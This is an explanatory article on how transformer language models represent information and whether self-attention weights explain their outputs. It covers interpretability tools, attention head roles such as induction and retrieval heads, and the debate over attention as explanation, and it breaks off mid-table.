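# How transformer language models represent what they have learned, and whether self-attention makes them easier to inspect

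## What can be inspected inside a transformer language model?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and gives each item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its designers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it. A trained model can correctly finish a sentence about metformin even though nobody programmed in the fact that metformin is a diabetes drug. Interpretability research tries to find out what such a model has learned and how it produces its outputs.

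Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for machine translation. It uses self-attention, a step in which each word draws on other words according to numerical weights that anyone with the model's files can print out. They remarked in passing, "As side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models." Whether it does depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a model represents, such as whether the numbers it computes from a medical note encode the patient's sex. The second is what caused a particular output. The numbers may encode the patient's sex without affecting the output, because a model can hold information that none of its later steps use.

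### From a sentence to a prediction

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the unfinished sentence "The patient takes metformin for", many models would split "metformin" into pieces, but this example treats each of the five words as one token. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that belongs to that vocabulary item. In the original transformer, these vectors had 512 entries, and Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each one to represent word order. Most current models instead introduce position later, inside the attention step, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

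From here on each token has a running vector, its residual stream. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who described the transformer as a series of layers that read from this vector and add their results back to it. For a model with $L$ layers, a token's final vector is therefore a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

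Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward steps of layer $\ell$ add. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Because the finished vector is a sum, a researcher can separate it into what each component added.

Attention moves information between tokens. At the start, the vector at "for" holds nothing but that word and perhaps its position, and nobody could name a disease from it. The information has to come from "metformin". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original model, and each head multiplies every token's residual vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what sort of information a position has to offer, and the value is the content that the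 head carries away if it reads there. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors, which would slow training. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each of a token's scores and divides by the total, so each token gets positive attention weights that add up to 1. A model that predicts the next token also masks later positions, so they get a weight of zero.

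For example, suppose that keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and consider one head at the position "for". We leave out "The" and "takes" to keep the sum short.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.48) |
| metformin | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) | (2.68, 0) |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

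The last column adds up to (2.77, 0.57). Another learned matrix converts this result into a vector as long as those in the residual stream, and the head adds that vector to the residual stream at "for".

Now change one thing. Leave all the scores alone and set the value vector of "metformin" to (0, 0). The attention weight on "metformin" is still 0.67, and a picture of the weights would look exactly as before, but the head's output is now (0.09, 0.57) and nothing from "metformin" has reached "for". Attention weights show where a head reads. The content sits in the value vectors, and behind them in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues put this in terms of matrices: the query and key matrices settle which tokens a head reads from, the value and output matrices settle what it moves, and the two pairs are separate. (Attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention whatever their meaning,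 exploit this separation.)

Attention weights are harder to interpret in deeper layers because the vector at each position mixes information from several words. After the first layer, the vector at "metformin" also contains information that attention heads have added from "patient" and "takes". A large weight on "metformin" in layer 20 is therefore a weight on that position, and the information there may have come from another word. There are also many weights to inspect. BERT, an early transformer from Google, has 144 heads, so a text of five tokens yields 5 × 5 × 144 = 3,600 weights.

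The feed-forward step comes after attention in each layer and treats every token separately. In the original transformer it is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the max sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 512. The 2,048 numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Zhang and colleagues adopt a common interpretation in which each neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its weights in the first matrix determine the pattern that activates it, and its weights in the second determine the vector it adds to the residual stream. Neurons in these layers could respond to the vector at "metformin" and add information related to diabetes, which a later head could carry to "for".

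After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each vocabulary item. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives this step as $\text{logits} = h_L W_U$. The logits are raw scores, which another softmax turns into probabilities. If "diabetes" has the highest probability, the model can append it to the text and repeat the process. Researchers can inspect every number in this computation, including the embeddings, attention weights, value vectors, neuron activations, and the residual stream after each layer, but it is difficult to work out what any of them represent.

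### Neurons, concepts and directions

Most neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", including ones that people have no name for. A neuron that fired only for diabetes would make inspection easy, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons that respond to a single concept seem to be rare in large language models.

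The leading explanation is that models store concepts as directions. A direction is a pattern across all the entries of a vector, and a concept is present to the degree that the vector points that way. In symbols,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the current text expresses it. To read a concept off, take the dot product $\phi_i^\top h$. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model has many more of these directions than its vectors have entries.

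Three diseases can be represented in two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, with diabetes at (1, 0), asthma at (−0.5, 0.87) and anaemia at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about diabetes alone gives the vector (1, 0). Its readings along the three directions are 1 for diabetes and −0.5 for each of the others, so the result is exactly right if negative readings count as zero. A text about diabetes and asthma gives the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both diseases still show up, but at half strength, a loss called interference. With all three diseases present, the directions cancel to (0, 0). The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together, which is true of most concepts in most texts. Each disease alone makes the first entry of the vector nonzero, so that entry is a polysemantic neuron.

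*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can learn to store more properties than they have dimensions. Networks with two dimensions for five artificial properties stored more than two of them once the properties were rare enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that in larger models, rare concepts are natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

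It is unsettled how far this picture holds in large models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish it, because they also appear when concepts have perfectly separate directions that are rotated away from the neuron axes. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect directions to line up with the axes, since Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea of straight directions as working hypotheses, and they cite concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces. Most of the tools below assume that a concept is a direction, which is a good first guess.

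### The tools

The methods differ in the claims they can support. Shi and colleagues rank these claims on a scale from showing that a concept is present in a representation to explaining the model's computation. Reading numbers off the model supports only the lower claims, while the higher ones require changing something and observing the output.

**Probe.** A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's representations. To test for knowledge of diabetes drugs, one could collect a thousand sentences about medicines, label each by whether the medicine treats diabetes, save the residual vector $h$ from some layer, and fit

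$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ turns the score into a probability. The language model itself stays fixed. If the probe classifies new sentences well, the property is readable from that layer, though the model need not make any use of it. Repeating the exercise layer by layer shows where the property is easiest to read.

**Sparse autoencoder.** A probe needs a concept that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a representation as a few active units out of a very large set, and researchers call these units features. An encoder computes the feature strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

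$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the scores (0.3, 2.1, 0.1, 1.4) become (0, 2.1, 0, 1.4), and the decoder builds $\hat{h}$ from 2.1 times the second feature's direction plus 1.4 times the fourth's. Training adjusts the matrices to make the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small. Earlier versions had no fixed $k$ and instead penalized the total of all strengths, which also weakened features that were plainly present. Barez and colleagues report usual values of $k$ from 32 to 150, and Zhang and colleagues give typical dictionary sizes of 16 to 128 times the length of the vector. The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each feature most and propose what they have in common. Even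 a persuasive label doesn't establish whether the model uses the feature.

**Ablation.** Remove something and see what changes. The thing removed can be a word in the input, a neuron, an attention head or a feature. With $F$ for the output of interest, say the logit of "diabetes", the effect of a component $o$ is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{with } o \text{ removed}) - F(\text{intact})$$

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. That can push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, so researchers often replace the output with the head's average over many texts, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

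**Activation patching.** Here the researcher replaces a component's activation, the numbers it produces on one text, with those it produced on another. If $M$ is a measure of the output, $x$ the text and $\tilde{h}_S$ the activation brought in for component $S$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model stopped giving the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. The probability recovered most when they restored feed-forward layers at the words "Space Needle", fairly early in the model, or attention layers at the final token, later on. In a medical example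 from the same survey, Ahsan and colleagues swapped a male-associated representation into a model that was writing about a female patient. The text changed from "Ms." to "Mr.", and the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no.

**Steering.** Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to get the direction $v$ is to take the average representation of texts that show some property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly $v$ is added. If adding a "diabetes" direction makes the model mention blood sugar where it otherwise would not, the direction has a causal effect on the output. This does not establish that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, since a large enough addition may change the output through a different mechanism.

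**Attribution.** Attribution gives every part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Ablating the words one by one is a slow way to get such scores. A faster one uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input approximates the effect of removing it, but the approximation can fail badly. Imagine an output that rises with an input until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 3 the gradient is zero, although the whole output came from raising that input. Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

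$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/3, by the distance, 3, gives the right answer, 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the baseline. But they depend on the baseline, and for text it is seldom obvious what a neutral one would be.

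### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these tools, as well as attention weights, can produce something that looks like an explanation. Kadem and Zheng set out two separate standards for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people. It is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, so that removing what it marks as important changes the output and removing the rest does not.

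Their example is a sentiment classifier that attends to emotional words. Such a classifier might mark a film review as positive while attending mostly to the word "wonderful", and most readers would accept that word as the reason. But deleting "wonderful" might leave the classification unchanged, while deleting the "9/10" at the end of the review reverses it. The attention map would then be plausible but unfaithful, and inspecting the map alone would not reveal this. Such cases are a practical worry. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) recounts experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns left a model's prediction almost unchanged.

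A faithful explanation can look odd or even wrong to an expert, because the model may solve the task in a way no person would. An explanation's agreement with a doctor's or chemist's judgement is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

Removal tests can also mislead. If the review contains both "9/10" and "four and a half stars", and either is enough for the classifier to reach its verdict, deleting one of them changes nothing. A researcher who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and must delete both to see that the verdict depended on the ratings.

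## What do attention patterns show about how a model works?

Researchers were trying to interpret attention weights before the transformer existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a translation system built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. Earlier recurrent systems compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector and translated long sentences badly. The new system kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for every word it produced.

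Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and called it "an intuitive way to inspect" which words correspond. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European". For the "l'" in "l'homme", the weights covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on its noun.

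Translation was an easy case to interpret because anyone who knows both languages can check the grid, and there was only one set of weights for each output word. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and most of their weights connect words within a single text, where there is often no right answer to compare them with.

Vaswani and colleagues supported their "side benefit" remark with a few example maps in an appendix. In one, several heads in the fifth of six layers link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads concentrate the attention weights of "its" on very few words, apparently to identify what the pronoun refers to. The maps suggest what these heads may do, but the paper reports no test of whether the translations depended on them.

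Some researchers still claim that attention helps make models interpretable. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, call attention "an interpretable model-internal signal", though they add that the weights do not directly determine outputs. In physics, Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, say attention-based models can "furnish interpretable insights". But they also removed the feed-forward steps between their own model's attention layers to make it easier to interpret, which suggests that they did not find attention alone sufficient.

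### What the claim could mean

The strongest form of the claim that attention is interpretable, and the hardest to defend, is that the weights explain individual outputs. If a model attends to "insulin" and predicts diabetes, for example, "insulin" would be the reason for the prediction. But a head can give a word a large weight even when the word contributes nothing to the head's output, and experiments from 2019 onwards found further problems.

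A more modest claim is that individual heads have recognisable roles. A role describes what a head does over thousands of texts, so researchers can test the claim by measuring the head's behaviour, predicting what it will do on new text, and then removing the head. The claim could be true even if no attention map explained any particular output.

The claim might also be that the architecture makes the flow of information traceable, and here there is a good argument from the mathematics. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. What one head moves from position $j$ to position $i$ is

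$$A_{ij}\; h_j W_V W_O$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $h_j$ is the residual vector at $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. With the weights held fixed, doubling any part of $h_j$ doubles its share of what arrives. A researcher can therefore split $h_j$ into concepts and calculate exactly how much of each one the head delivers. In a recurrent network, by contrast, information from word 5 reaches word 100 through 95 successive updates, each of which mixes it with other material. Vaswani and colleagues pointed to the short paths in self-attention as a reason why transformers should learn long-range connections more easily, but short paths also help a person who is tracing them.

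One difficulty is the number of paths. Information can pass through one head after another, and with 12 heads per layer there are almost three million ways to pick one head from each of six layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Another difficulty is that the formula takes $A_{ij}$ as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to $j$.

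### Heads that follow grammar

Much of the early evidence for such roles came from BERT. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested how well each of its 144 heads could pick out grammatically related words. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations, and compared them with a crude rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the one two places back.

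| Relation | Best head, % correct | Fixed-distance rule, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The fixed-distance column matters as much as the other one because a rule about word order sometimes does as well as a head. Such a rule matches the head that scores 70% on noun pairs, but word order cannot explain the result for direct objects. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing correctly 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. BERT's training included no grammatical labels. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked at links of meaning between a verb and its participants. It left out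 pairs of neighbouring words, so that a head could not succeed just by attending to the next word, and still identified two heads that picked out such links.

The match between these heads' attention and grammatical rules shows that the weights contain grammatical information, but it doesn't show that the model needs these heads. Two studies from the same year tested this by removing heads from trained models.

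Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, worked with translation models whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They identified heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and a head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. Then they multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so that the model shut off the heads it could best do without. On one English–Russian dataset, it lost 38 of the 48 heads at a cost of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard 100-point score for translation quality. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to go. (Kadem and Zheng's review describes the neighbouring-word heads as among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues report the opposite.)

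Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without any further training. In a large English–French model, they deleted the encoder's 96 heads one at a time. Only eight deletions changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it. Most of the heads were still useful. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, they could take out about 20% before quality visibly suffered, or 40% in BERT, and after that it fell sharply. Many heads can compensate for one another, so deleting one alone reveals little. Voita and colleagues could remove far more heads because they continued training the model. During that training, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words changed roles and took over grammatical work from removed heads.

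Recent theoretical work suggests reasons for this mixture of specialisation and redundancy. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that splitting the key vectors among several heads reduces interference between relations that the model stores in superposition, although heads that are too small cannot represent a relation properly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, roughly one head per hidden feature is enough, so with eight heads and three features, about five heads could be removed. That result holds for variants of softmax that let an irrelevant head reduce its attention. Under ordinary softmax, a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to spreads its weight over irrelevant tokens, which makes the attention map noisy.

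Studies of grammar heads also tested each head only on grammar. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, over a wide range of text. One head was already known to help the model estimate the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also does two unrelated things. It connects the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Luger and colleagues had already recognised the behaviour with years when they were surprised to find that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the attention maps nor their analysis of features had revealed this limit.

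### Induction heads

The best-understood role involves two heads that work together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how models continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given the meaningless sequence "lamp river nine coat lamp", a model with induction heads will give a high probability to "river" as the next word, because "river" followed "lamp" earlier.

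First, a head in an early layer attends from "river" to the word just before it, "lamp", and copies information about "lamp" into the residual stream at "river". The vector at "river" now encodes both that this token is "river" and that "lamp" came before it.

When the model reaches the second "lamp", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes a query that matches any position preceded by "lamp". The key at "river" encodes that the previous word is "lamp", so the dot product is large and "river" gets most of the attention. The head's value and output matrices then copy "river" to the last position and raise its logit. The same procedure works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

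In an attention map, the second "lamp" attends to "river", not the first "lamp". A reader looking at this head alone would see a strong link between two unrelated words. The link makes sense only if the reader also looks at the earlier head.

Researchers find induction heads by measuring this pattern. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, feed the model 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that each repeated token gives to the token that came next the first time:

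$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \rightarrow r_{i+1})$$

Dividing by the total attention keeps each score between 0 and 1, and the scores are averaged over 1,000 sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on which words ordinarily go together.

Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant a model's ability to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. They found that the heads appear early in training, just as this ability suddenly improves. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was correlational.

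### Two ablation tests with different results

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 130 million to one billion parameters, then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This hurt in-context learning more than removing the same number of random heads. To that extent, the experiment confirmed the role that researchers had inferred from the heads' attention patterns.

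They also tried to strengthen the pattern by mixing short snippets of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of some models. Induction activity went up, but the models did not become consistently better at learning from examples in the prompt. Ablating the top induction heads caused the largest relative losses in the models trained only on natural text. The models with more induction activity depended less on their top induction heads, probably because the extra activity was spread over more heads that could replace one another. A stronger pattern is therefore not a reliable sign that a model depends on it more.

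Yin and Steinhardt found a more serious problem when they tested 12 models with up to seven billion parameters on tasks where the prompt gives ten worked examples and then a new case. Besides induction heads, they looked at function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. If the answers in a prompt are shuffled so the examples no longer make sense, inserting a function-vector head's usual output for the task helps the model find the right answer.

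Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap, but each group tends to score rather high on the other's measure. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry information about the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still did a lot of damage. Sabry and Belz chose heads by their induction score and compared them with random heads, so the removal of heads that also carry task information may explain part of the loss they measured.

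Induction heads copy repeated sequences, as their attention pattern suggests, but this copying is not the main way a model learns tasks from examples. The choice of measure contributed to the mistaken inference that it was. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares predictions late and early in a text, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Yin and Steinhardt also observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, so a role found in a partly trained model may be gone by the end.

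### Retrieval heads

An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Retrieval heads find and copy from a passage that answers a question, even one thousands of words back. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them with a test in which a researcher hides a short sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model about it.

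*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which uses these heads as a starting point for improving models on long texts, describes how to detect them. Each time the model generates a token of the answer, a head gets credit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token just generated. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens it copies in this way, averaged over many tests. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies six of them, it scores 0.6 on that test.

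This is better evidence than an attention map alone, because the score counts attention only when it matches what the model wrote. It is still a correlation, since a head could attend to the right token while a different head copies it. Two observations in the 2024 study make a causal role more likely. Models produced by further training of the same base model keep the same retrieval heads. Also, some methods that save memory by discarding parts of the stored context make models less accurate about facts in the text, which the study attributes to losing information that retrieval heads need.

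Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a broader version of this role. Earlier work had described it as selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, it copied many kinds of content that the model had marked as relevant, including the label in a sentiment task and material in a dialogue between two speakers. They think the head has one general role but are not sure, because they could not describe that role precisely enough to test.

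### Why a head attends where it does

All these roles rest on where heads attend. To explain that, researchers now take apart the score behind each attention weight. Before scaling and softmax, this score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both come from residual vectors. If a sparse autoencoder has rewritten the two vectors as sums of features, $h_q \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ and $h_k \approx \sum_j \beta_j \phi_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

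$$(h_q W_Q)\cdot(h_k W_K) \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \beta_j\, (\phi_i W_Q)\cdot(\phi_j W_K)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of the features, and the last part is a fixed number for each head that specifies how well the two features match. Kamath and colleagues applied this to a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". With invented numbers, the score between the second "Aunt" and "Sally" might break down like this:

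| Feature at "Aunt" (strength) | Feature at "Sally" (strength) | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| an aunt's name is due (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| an aunt's name is due (2) | first name (2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| sadness (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |
| sadness (1) | first name (2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Three quarters of the total of 4.0 comes from one pair, and that pair is a readable reason for the attention.

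The method fills a gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs, diagrams that show how features in a model influence one another and the output. The original graphs treated attention weights as given. For this text, they showed that the model wrote "Sally" because information had come from the token "Sally", which is true but explains little. By breaking down the attention scores, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combine a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. They tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention,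 they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

The same analysis examined how the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

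Luger and colleagues used this decomposition to explain induction heads that seem to depart from the usual induction pattern. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The features show that the head matches sounds. A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

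Another of their cases shows that attention maps can mislead anyone who looks only at the words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambian features into the vector at "a", so the later head was responding to a mismatch between two countries. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

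The method explains the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, which researchers still have to look through by hand. It also relies on the features that the sparse autoencoder has learned, and leaves unexplained whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. They find that high attention scores arise when a query and a key line up within one of these parts.

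## Do attention weights identify the words behind a prediction?

In 2019, researchers argued over the strongest claim made for attention, that its weights explain individual outputs. Most of their experiments used small recurrent classifiers instead of transformers. Such a classifier reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words forwards and backwards and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. One attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction is

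$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. There is only one set of weights for each text, and everything the classifier uses has to pass through one weighted average. If attention weights explain predictions anywhere, one might expect them to do so here.

### Comparing attention with other measures

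Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter according to other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They tested this on film reviews, news articles, question answering and two tasks with hospital discharge summaries. In the diabetes task, the classifier had to recognise whether a summary carried the billing code for diabetes. In the anaemia task, it had to tell chronic from acute cases among patients who all had anaemia. These summaries are long, about 1,900 words for diabetes and 2,200 for anaemia.

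For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by the gradient of the output with the attention weights held fixed, and by leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a single word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.4, two rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

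They also trained classifiers with a much simpler encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the results. The ranges below cover the two classes in each task.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
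| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

The difference between the two encoders suggests why attention weights can fail to identify the words behind a prediction. A heatmap assigns each weight to one word, but in a recurrent network or the deeper layers of a transformer, each weighted vector contains information from several words.

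Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, with τ higher by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that τ may be lower because most words in a discharge summary are irrelevant and their ranking is arbitrary, but this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

### Replacing the weights

To test the other property, they kept a trained classifier's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even in texts where one word had received most of the attention. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks.

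For one film review, the classifier put much of its attention on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The search found different weights that emphasised "was" but still produced an output of 0.01. A reader who saw only a heatmap of the second set of weights would get a different and implausible explanation of the same prediction.

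Diabetes was a partial exception. When the classifier recognised a diabetic patient, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the classifier has to attend to them. For patients without the diabetes code, almost any weights would give the same prediction, perhaps because no particular word in a summary shows that a patient is not diabetic.

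### Erasing the weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether attention ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed.

Here is a review of three sentences with invented numbers. A positive total means a positive classification.

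| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for "positive" | Weight without A | Weight without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | 0.71 |
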